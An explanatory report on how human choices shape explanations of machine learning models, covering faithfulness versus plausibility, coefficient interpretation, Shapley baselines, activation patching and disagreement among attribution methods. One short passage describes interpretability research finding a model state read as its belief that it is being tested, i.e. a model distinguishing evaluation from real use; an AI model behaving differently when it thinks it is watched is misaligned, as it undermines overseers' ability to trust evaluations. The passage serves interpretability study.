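# How human judgement turns evidence from machine learning models into explanations

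## The parts of an explanation and where people decide

A machine learning model is a mathematical function whose details come from data instead of from a programmer. It takes in a list of numbers, called features, and returns a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die, from features such as age and existing illnesses. The function contains adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these weights until the model's predictions come close to the known outcomes of many past cases. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the hospital can run the model on new patients.

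A doctor who receives such a prediction will often want to know why the model made it. The field of explainable AI tries to answer that question. An engineer with full access to the model can print every number in it and still be unable to explain the prediction to the doctor. Somebody has to choose which numbers to use and say what they mean in terms the doctor can follow.

### The numbers inside a model

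A toy network, invented for this report, contains every kind of information that a designer (the person who builds an explanation) could read from a real one. It takes two features, x₁ and x₂. A single unit in the middle computes 3x₁ − 4x₂, or zero if that is negative. The network's output is half the unit's value, plus 1.

When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the unit's value is 2 and the output is 2. The weights 3, −4 and 0.5 and the added 1 are the same for every input. The unit's value is an activation, a number that exists only while the network processes one particular input. In a large language model, an activation is a long list of such numbers, called a vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes it as the state of the computation at one layer, which is one stage in the model's chain of calculations. A gradient measures how fast the output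 changes when something else changes slightly. Here the gradient is 1.5 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. If x₂ rises to 2, the unit's value and both gradients drop to zero, although the weights stay the same.

If we compare the sizes of the gradients, x₂ mattered more for the output of 2, by 2 to 1.5. But if we multiply each gradient by its feature's value, x₁ mattered more, because it added 3 while x₂ subtracted 2. Both calculations are correct, but they use different meanings of "mattered", and studying the network further won't settle which to use because the network doesn't contain a definition of the word. We can keep both answers in mind when there are only two features, but a real model may have billions of weights, and its activations have no labels.

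### Evidence, interpretation, explanation

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, offered a vocabulary for the step from number to meaning, and the journal version, Rizzo et al. (2025), extended it. They describe a model M as a chain of transformation steps from an input x to an output ŷ. In a neural network, the steps are typically layers. At each step, training selects one of a great many functions that would have worked, and different functions can lead to the same result. In their example, a model that tells zebras from salmon might use stripes and gills, or savannah and river, and its correct answers would look the same either way.

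An explanation, in their account, has two separable parts. The evidence e is information taken from the model, its input, its output or some combination, and the computation that produces it is the evidence extractor, ξ:

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

The interpretation g is a hypothesis about what the evidence means and how the model uses it. Applying the interpretation to the evidence gives the explanation, which answers somebody's why-question:

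E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

If the question concerns the model as a whole rather than one prediction, this shortens to E = g(e, M). In the toy network, the gradient calculation is ξ and the pair (1.5, −2) is e. One possible g is the rule that the larger a gradient's magnitude, the more its feature mattered, which yields the explanation that x₂ mattered most. Another g multiplies each gradient by its feature's value first, and from the same evidence it yields the explanation that x₁ mattered most. The last part is the interface, the format in which the reader sees the explanation, such as a sentence, a bar chart or a picture with some regions coloured in.

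Separating evidence from interpretation is useful because they fail in different ways. Evidence such as a gradient can be incomplete, or the code that extracts it can have a bug, but only an interpretation of it can be false. Rizzo and colleagues therefore require an interpretation, like an experimental hypothesis, to be testable and to state which quantity depends on which. Some popular interpretations have done badly by that standard, including the reading of attention weights (the weights with which a language model mixes information from different words) as the importance of each word.

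Rizzo et al. name three steps that require human intuition. The designer must see that some data from the model could serve to explain it, the designer must then interpret that data, and the reader must be able to make sense of the result. They mention in passing an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow around them. This case can be extended to illustrate all three steps, none of which follows from the pixels alone. A designer thinks of computing which pixels the output is most sensitive to. These turn out to lie in the white area around the dog, and the designer concludes that the model relies on the snowy background. A reader then has to connect this reliance with the worry that the model will miss a husky on a sofa.

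The framework defines evidence as "objective information stemming from the model", but the journal version also states that identifying data as evidence is a human act. Both statements can hold, provided that "objective" means only that two designers who run the same extractor on the same model will get the same numbers. The designer still chooses which of the dozens of extractors to run. Some extractors also do substantial processing of their own, so their scores, though reproducible, depend on decisions their developers made. SHAP, for instance, scores each feature by running the model on many altered versions of the input. Rizzo et al. concede that tools of this kind add a layer of abstraction and possible bias.

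Forming the interpretation carries a risk that Rizzo and colleagues draw from research on how people explain one another. People explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, whether or not these caused it, and they do the same with machines. Šekrst and Geld discuss an example. Researchers at Anthropic used a method that turns a model's activations into English sentences, and found an internal state that differs between test situations and real use. The sentences described this state as the model's belief that it was being tested. That may be right, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked the artificial wording of test prompts would have passed the same checks. Human readers find the explanation based on belief more natural.

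### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

An explanation can go down well with its reader and be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separate words for the two qualities involved. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. (Rizzo and colleagues define plausibility a little differently, as agreement with the user's own understanding of the model. The two can come apart, since a surprising explanation may still convince, and it is the convincing that matters in what follows.)

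An explanation can be faithful, convincing, both or neither, and the husky classifier offers an example of each combination. "It relied on the snow" is faithful, and most people will find it convincing once they have seen the pictures. "It relied on the shape of the muzzle" is convincing but unfaithful. A printout of the model's weights is as faithful as possible but convinces nobody. "It relied on the dog's name" is neither faithful nor convincing.

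Actual language models vary in much the same way. *LExT* (2025) scored several models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored fairly high on both plausibility and faithfulness. MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral, two models specialised in medicine, gave highly plausible explanations with low faithfulness, and Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored low on both. These results show that medical training and fluent medical prose don't guarantee faithfulness. The scores depend on the paper's own way of measuring the two qualities, and the models are old by now, so the scores are no guide to which model to trust today.

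Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that the plausible but unfaithful case may be the worst of the four. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. An unconvincing explanation would at least have made the judge wary. Rizzo and colleagues conclude that an interpretation must be faithful and that plausibility is only desirable, though whether designers should aim for plausibility at all is disputed.

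Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which explanations seem right cannot detect those that misrepresent the model's reasons, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People's ratings measure only plausibility. Measuring how well people perform with the explanations doesn't help either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Suppose a system highlights parts of a text as the reasons for its answer, but picks random nouns and verbs when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and so make better decisions. The tool is therefore useful, even though everything it presents as the model's reasons is false by construction.

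They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation that people can understand is an approximation, so it loses information and will always depart from the model on some input. Finding one such input is easy and proves little. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use and kind of input.

### Linear regression

Some models supposedly escape all this because they are simple enough to explain themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other, and the simplest model of all shows why. A linear regression predicts by adding up weighted features:

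f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

An invented model predicts days in hospital as 1, plus 0.1 times the patient's age in years, plus 0.5 times the number of earlier admissions. For a 70-year-old with two earlier admissions, it predicts 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 days. The evidence is the three coefficients, which describe the model completely.

A coefficient's size depends on the units of its feature, so it doesn't by itself show how much the feature matters. The coefficient for admissions is five times as large as the one for age, and a designer who equates size with importance will report that admissions matter most. But ages differ by decades and admissions by one or two. If the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, is 20 years for age and 1 for admissions, then a typical difference in age shifts the prediction by 2 days and a typical difference in admissions by half a day. Recording age in months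 would shrink its coefficient to about 0.008 without changing any prediction. Rizzo and colleagues therefore say that a larger coefficient means a larger contribution only if the features are first put on a common scale. Given that condition, they see no room for doubt about faithfulness and worry only that a non-expert may not follow. That is a reasonable guess, but they give no data on readers to support it.

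The part about faithfulness deserves more doubt than they allow. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a two-feature example. One feature is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The model recovers the signal perfectly by computing x₁ − x₂, so its weights are 1 and −1. If s = 5, the output is 5 whether d is 3 (inputs 8 and 3) or 100 (inputs 105 and 100). Judged by the size of their weights, the two features are equally important, yet x₂ carries no information about the signal. Putting the features on a common scale doesn't fix this, because x₂ still has a large weight. If s and d are independent and equally spread, the rescaled weights are about 1.4 and −1.

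Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, and Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a substantial weight on age may well conclude, wrongly, that age is linked to the disease.

Whether the explanation is unfaithful in such a case depends on its exact wording. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, explains that a coefficient relates a feature to the target while all other features stay constant. Under that reading the −1 is right. If x₁ stays constant while the disturbance rises by one, the signal must have fallen by one, so the output should fall too. *Are Linear Regression Models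 White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) objects that real features change together, so "all else constant" describes a situation that hardly ever occurs. This is a fair objection to the usefulness of the statement, but it doesn't make the statement false. The statement "x₂ tells us something about the target" is false, however. "The model uses x₂" is hard to assess at all, and Haufe and colleagues think that examples like this call the notion of using a feature into question.

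Rizzo and colleagues can therefore conclude only that the coefficients are faithful to the model's arithmetic. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that a faithful explanation describes what the model computes but does not establish the causal structure of the world. A doctor looking for something to treat needs to know the causes, and may not notice that the explanation does not establish them.

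### Putting a number on the whole

Rizzo and colleagues also propose a way to score an explanation. Each transformation step i that the evidence touches gets two numbers. One is the explanatory potential εᵢ, which measures how much of the model's computation the evidence can bear on. The other is φᵢ, the faithfulness of the interpretation at that step. An explanation is faithful to some extent if both exceed zero, and its overall faithfulness could be the weighted sum

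Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

They offer this function only as an example, but it shows how very different explanations can get the same score. Suppose an explanation covers two steps, with invented values ε = (0.3, 0.1) and φ = (0.9, 0.2). Its score is 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.29. Another explanation covers a single step with ε = 0.58 and φ = 0.5, and it also scores 0.29. The first is very accurate about one step and nearly worthless about the other, while the second is mediocre about a larger share of the model. Someone deciding whether to rely on either explanation would want to know about this difference.

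Dividing by the sum of the ε values helps a bit. It turns the score into an average faithfulness, 0.725 for the first explanation and 0.5 for the second, but the average still doesn't show that one part of the first explanation has a faithfulness of only 0.2. In the plain sum, no term can be negative, so adding a claim never lowers the score, however bad the claim. That nearly worthless part raised the first explanation's total from 0.27 to 0.29. A designer could therefore seek a high Φ by making a claim about every step, with little regard for whether the claims were true.

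Rizzo and colleagues compute ε for attention weights as the number of parameters in the attention layer divided by the number in the whole model. This is easy to calculate, but it measures only size, and the output can depend far more on one layer than on another of the same size. For SHAP, they divide the number of predictions that the method computed by the number of possible samples in the neighbourhood of the input. They allow that this neighbourhood may be infinite, but then ε is zero for any finite amount of computing, and by their own condition no SHAP explanation could be faithful to any extent. Even when neither problem arises, a share of parameters and a share of samples are different kinds of quantity, so there is no reason to expect ε = 0.1 to mean the same thing for both.

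Rizzo and colleagues leave open how to measure φ and expect different kinds of explanation to need different measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary by task and model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that these proxies are not all rough estimates of the same thing. They put eight existing measures for feature scores and selected features into a common form and prove that, among three of the best known, any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

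Two of those three can be calculated by hand, and both apply to explanations that pick out some words of a text as the reasons for a model's prediction. Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when only the picked words remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the picked words are deleted, so a large drop is good. For example, a model might rate how positive a review is by starting from 0.1, adding 0.6 if the review contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and adding 0.2 if it contains "cheap". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

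One explanation is the word "superb". Keeping only that word lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and deleting it leaves the score at 0.9 because "wonderful" is still there. Another explanation is the word "cheap". Keeping only that word lowers the score to 0.3, and deleting it lowers the score to 0.7. "Superb" is more faithful by sufficiency, because the score drops less when only that word is kept. "Cheap" is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because the score drops more when it is deleted. Neither measurement is wrong, and more data would not make them agree.

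Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to the explanations themselves. Highlighting a word can mean that the verdict depends on it or that the word alone would have been enough to produce the verdict. "Superb" was nearly enough on its own but was not needed. The highlight is compatible with both claims, so φ has no definite value until somebody says which is meant. Shanklin and colleagues think the explanation's purpose can often settle this, which seems right for the kinds of explanation they study. But someone still has to decide which claim is meant, and that decision is missing from the three points at which Rizzo et al. locate human intuition.

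## Choosing the question and extracting the evidence

"Superb" and "cheap" could each count as the more faithful explanation because nobody had said what a highlighted word was supposed to mean. A designer can avoid some of this trouble by settling the question before extracting any evidence. "Why did the model predict this?" is too vague because it doesn't specify what to compare the prediction with, whether the answer should cover one case or all of them, whether it concerns the model or the world, or how people will use it.

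### Why this output rather than another

Suppose a language model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and continues with "Mary". Someone who asks "Why Mary?" could mean "Why Mary rather than John?", which is about how the model chose between two people, or "Why Mary rather than 'the'?", which is partly about why the model produced a name at all.

Designers can turn such a contrast into a number. Before a language model produces its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and measure Logit("Paris") − Logit("Rome"). If this logit difference is 2, the model gives "Paris" e² (about 7.4) times the probability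 of "Rome".

The contrast can change which part of the model looks important. Suppose one component raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 2 each, and another raises only "Mary", by 1. For "Mary" rather than "John", the first component contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. For "Mary" rather than "the", they contribute 2 and 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it leaves out components that boost all names equally. This helps a designer who wants to know how the model tells the two people apart, but the omitted components matter if the designer wants to know why the model produced a name.

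A model with a single output needs a different contrast, because it has no second score to subtract. If a hospital model puts a patient's risk of death at 0.8, the designer can ask why it predicts 0.8 for this patient rather than the 0.3 it predicts for another patient, real or invented. That other patient is the baseline, the reference input against which the designer measures each feature's contribution.

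### One case or all, the model or the world

A doctor treating one patient and an engineer maintaining the model need different explanations. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort the people who need explanations into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. They match operators and subjects with explanations of single predictions, and developers and validators with explanations of the model's general behaviour. This is only a rough guide, because an auditor investigating a complaint, for example, needs an explanation of the single prediction behind it.

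Averaging many explanations of single predictions doesn't always explain the whole model. If a feature raises the predicted risk by 3 points for half the patients and lowers it by 3 points for the rest, its average contribution is zero. A designer who reported only that average would lead an auditor to believe that the model doesn't use the feature, even though it changes every patient's predicted risk.

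Rizzo et al. also separate explaining a model from explaining the data and the world behind it. People who collect data leave their own perspectives and biases in it. Tools such as SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model to a complicated model's outputs near one input) describe how a model produces its predictions but often reveal little about the data.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) illustrates the danger of confusing the two. It compared explanations for pairs of different models that had made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8.0% the two models had none of the three in common. The 76.8% figure may overstate the problem, since a tiny change can swap the third and fourth most important features, but the 8.0% figure is harder to dismiss because a swap like that wouldn't replace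 all three.

In some cases, a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) make the same prediction, but a person's sex is among the top three features only for the logistic regression. An audit would then flag possible sex discrimination in that model but not in XGBoost. Both explanations may be accurate, since the models may work differently. An auditor who must approve or reject one of the models can use its explanation, but a researcher can't use it to learn whether sex affects the outcome in reality, because two models of the same reality gave different explanations.

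### What would follow from each answer

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, ask designers to work out what they will do with a result before they have it. They call this intervention planning. The plan covers what would make the team trust the model more or less, when a surprising or unsurprising result would point to a failed model, a bug or a discovery, and whether any SHAP value would change how the team uses the model. They doubt that anybody needs an explanation if no decision depends on it.

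Suppose the designer of a hospital's risk model worries that it relies on which ward a patient is in, because doctors send the sickest patients to one ward. The team could agree that if the ward shifts the predicted risk by more than 5 percentage points for a typical patient, they will retrain the model without it. If the shift is below 1 point, they will use the model as it is, and if it is in between, they will test the model on another hospital's patients. The designer then knows to extract the ward's contribution, in percentage points, for typical patients. A chart of the ten most important features might not include it. If the hospital would use the model whatever the ward contributed, the team doesn't need to calculate the contribution.

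Surprising results are harder to plan for. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for a formula that fits gravitational data. It returns Newton's formula for potential energy with an unexpected extra term, α/r³. A physicist from before the 1920s could attribute the term to the way the program weighs simplicity, distrust the fit, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. Physicists who wait until they have seen the term to decide how to interpret it can rationalise whichever conclusion they hoped for.

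Gambhir and colleagues advise against applying explanation methods to a finished model without such a plan. This seems too strict for debugging. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for explaining language models and describes a practitioner whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes. The words highlighted in the explanation look reasonable. An analysis of the model's internal features suggests that it doesn't separate fear from sadness well, and further checks reveal that two data sources numbered the emotions differently. It would have been hard to plan a search for that mismatch in advance. The story is only an illustration, but it shows why exploration can be safe. The explanation gave the practitioner a suspicion, which they then confirmed by checking the numbering. A plan matters more when a decision will be based on the explanation itself.

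### The settings of an extractor

Even a precise question leaves many settings open. INTERPRETO offers ten attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The designer can score tokens, words or sentences, and explain logits, probabilities or log probabilities. These options alone allow up to 90 combinations.

The library's developers had to use judgement in choosing each default. They chose words over tokens because fragments of words are hard to interpret. They chose logits over probabilities because probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of joy can rise just because the score for sadness fell. For gradient methods, the default is to multiply each gradient by the input. In the toy network with two features, this multiplication changed which feature ranked as most important, from x₂ to x₁. A designer who accepts the default is therefore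 choosing a definition of "mattered", perhaps without noticing.

To study internal features, the designer must also choose which layer's activations to read and which dataset to run through the model. One of the library's code examples reads a single point in the model and uses 100 news texts. The features it finds can't include patterns that never occur in those texts or that the model computes only in later layers.

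Finally, the designer decides what to leave out of the display. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one named the set of top features as the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Suppose four features contribute 0.40, 0.21, 0.20 and −0.19. A chart of the top three omits the only feature that lowered the prediction, although its contribution is almost as large in magnitude as two of those shown.

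### Shapley values and the baseline

Many attribution methods need a baseline, and Shapley values show how much depends on it. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. The calculation starts with every feature at its baseline value and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. Each feature gets the credit for the change in output when it switches. Since the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all orders:

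cᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here cᵢ is the contribution of feature i, F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

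For example, a model computes a customer's bill as f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of items and x₂ is the price. A customer who buys 2 items at a price of 3 pays 6. One possible baseline is a customer who bought nothing when the price was 2, which gives (0, 2) and a bill of 0. Another is a customer who got one free sample, which gives (1, 0) and also a bill of 0.

| Baseline | Order of switching | Credit to number of items | Credit to price |
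|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | items, then price | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | price, then items | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | **average** | **5** | **1** |
| (1, 0) | items, then price | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | price, then items | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | **average** | **1.5** | **4.5** |

Both pairs of averages add up to 6, but they rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Compared with someone who bought nothing, the customer pays 6 mainly because she bought something, but compared with someone who got a free sample, it is mainly because the items had a price. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the function x₁x₂ favours one comparison over the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about which question to answer. A shop manager who wants to know what changed since the free samples, for example, needs the baseline (1, 0).

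Adding another method doesn't help. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For this function, it gives the same values as the Shapley calculation, 5 and 1 with the baseline (0, 2) and 1.5 and 4.5 with the baseline (1, 0). A designer who tried only (0, 2) would see two well-known methods agree and might take this as confirmation that the number of items matters most.

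Designers often replace the single baseline with values from a whole dataset, and must then choose how to fill in the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) tells designers to check whether a method is interventional or conditional. An interventional method fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones, while a conditional method uses values that occur with the known ones in the data. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data the two are always equal, at 1 half the time and −1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), an interventional method gives x₁ a contribution of 1 and x₂ a contribution of 0. A conditional method gives each of them 0.5, because anyone who knows x₂ can work out x₁. Interventional methods suit questions about which features the model uses, and conditional methods suit questions about what the data reveal.

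Computing time also limits these choices, because each extra feature doubles the number of feature combinations. Krishna and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for a dataset with seven features, which required 128 combinations. Twenty features would have required more than a million, so they approximated the values using 3,000 samples.

### Activation patching

Designers face the same choice of comparison when the evidence comes from inside a model. Activation patching is an intervention that copies activations from one run of the model into another. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the designer runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The designer then runs it on a corrupted input, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. In a third run, again on the Colosseum prompt, the designer replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the Eiffel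 Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component probably matters for producing the answer. With LD for the logit difference between Paris and Rome, the score is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −4 and the patched run 2, the score is 6/8 = 0.75, which means that patching the component restored three quarters of the difference.

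Zhang and Nanda tested how much such scores depend on the settings. Earlier researchers had often corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", instead of replacing it with another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, the scores had a clear peak around layer 16, which suggested that the model retrieved facts there. With replacement, the peak was only a half to a fifth as high and hardly stood out.

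Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise may break the mechanism being studied as well as remove information. In sentences like the one about John and Mary, a smaller GPT-2 model has attention heads (components that move information between words) that help to produce the right name. These heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to Mary. When noise was added to the second "John", they gave 0.26 to Mary and 0.21 to John. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they recommend replacing the word instead of adding noise wherever a suitable replacement exists.

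The result also depends on which word the designer replaces. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that directly raise the right name's score. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the technique found all three.

The metric can also hide components. Some heads lower the right name's score, and patching should reveal them by making the right answer less probable. But in the corrupted run the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so it could fall no further than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here required a fall of about 0.027. Patching one of these heads lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to count. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed the head.

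Researchers also use these interventions to test a circuit, a small part of the model that supposedly does a particular task. They leave the circuit alone, overwrite the activations of everything else, and see how much of the logit difference remains. A score of 100% means the circuit does as well as the full model. The circuit for the John and Mary task, the most studied in language models, originally scored 87%.

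Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other settings. The score rose when they overwrote connections between components instead of whole components. It fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of an average over many, or when they overwrote at every word instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination of settings, scores ranged from below zero, where the remaining circuit scored John above Mary, to above 100%.

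Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3 and 1. Averaging first and then dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real circuit, and warned that the circuit matched the full model on average but not on many individual sentences.

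Some of the variation in the scores comes from asking different questions, so it doesn't mean the scores are useless. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny model that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. They knew its exact algorithm because the model had been compiled from a program instead of trained. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. If a researcher overwrites this connection with zeros, the position information disappears and the model fails, so the connection belongs to the circuit. But if they instead use activations from another input, the information stays the same and the connection seems unnecessary.

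Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, and three automatic search methods had failed to recover it fully. Those methods instead replaced activations with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

In the flowers sentence, overwriting with zeros tests for everything the model needs to say "Mary", including whatever makes it produce a name. Overwriting with an average over similar sentences that all call for a name leaves that part intact and tests only the choice between people. The replacement value therefore determines what "Mary" is contrasted with, as the words after "rather than" do in a question. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot separate the task from how they overwrite the rest of the model, and ask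 them to state both.

These experiments used small models that are now old, but researchers still face the same choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) again says that the choice of corrupted input matters, and it separates two directions of copying. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. The two can give different results if either of two components can produce the right answer, because corrupting one then changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. "Superb" did well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness for the same reason.

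The amount of computation required can force another compromise. Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt, so 100 components and 1,000 prompts require 100,000 runs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) therefore used an approximation based on gradients, which in its basic form needs only two forward runs and one backward run to score all the components. But *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied why language models make mistakes with brackets, found that such approximations gave no circuits with reasonable faithfulness scores, so it used exact patching.

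Another response is to stop relying on a single replacement value. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares replacing activations with zeros or averages to a procedure that checks every activation a continuous range of inputs could produce. The procedure gives a much stronger guarantee, though the designer still has to choose the range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several interventions and checking that the effect carries over to new prompts. Restoring the circuit should restore the behaviour, destroying it should destroy the behaviour, and patching unrelated activations should serve as a control. A circuit that passes all these tests is less likely to have succeeded only because of one favourable setting.

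### When methods disagree

Many designers find out about these choices when two tools give conflicting results. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because different methods use different scales. They were concerned when the methods differed on the top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

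Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens, using six methods and data from tables, news texts and images. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Another, rank agreement, counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both. For the top 11 words in the news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For images, the results depended on the unit scored. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), which scored whole regions of a picture, had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for two gradient methods that scored single pixels.

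Feature agreement looked better on a dataset of criminal defendants, but high scores are easy to get there because the dataset has only seven features and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, and two random sets share about 3.6 on average, so explanations that picked features at random would score about 0.71.

On this dataset, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, and the same split appeared in the toy network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that such methods compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed".

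Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third were based on intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

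Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two measured how closely each explanation matched the model. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, which is 12 of these 14 people. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to estimate reliably how common it is.

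### Grounds for choosing

Some of the participants' reasons for choosing a method are better than others. A method's publication date doesn't show whether it answers the question. Its theory can help, since Shapley values are guaranteed to add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. But if that difference is 6, contributions of 5 and 1 satisfy the guarantee, and so do 1.5 and 4.5. Custom has some practical basis, because exact Shapley values are feasible to compute for small tables.

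Intuition is a more tempting basis for choosing an explanation, and a more dangerous one, because a designer who always picks the explanation that looks right will discard surprising ones that would have exposed a bad model. An explanation that makes no sense is worth checking because it may reveal a bug. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three methods on a small model that classifies film reviews, and favoured Integrated Gradients partly because its highlights matched human intuition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, that match is evidence only that the highlights are plausible.

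Measuring faithfulness is better in principle, but it requires choosing a measure, and Shanklin and colleagues proved that well-known measures can conflict. It makes more sense to check first whether two methods actually disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes that designers check whether both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words. They should then compare the methods' baselines and how they treat missing features, and estimate each method's approximation error by running it with more compute. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

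Other researchers try to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This spares people confusion, but it produces a different model and doesn't show that the shared explanation is right. *GRANITE* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree, which helps in deciding where the choice of method matters least. But *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studied flood detection from radar images, warns that methods that agree closely can all be wrong. With the bill, for instance, both methods would have shared any mistake in the baseline.

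A designer who has written down the question can often use it to choose some settings. To answer "Why Mary rather than John?", the designer needs the difference between the two names' logits and a corrupted sentence in which the next word should still be a name. The designer can fix any remaining settings in advance, which Gambhir and colleagues compare to the way physicists blind their analyses. This prevents the designer from trying baselines until one gives a welcome answer, but the baseline chosen may still be a poor one.

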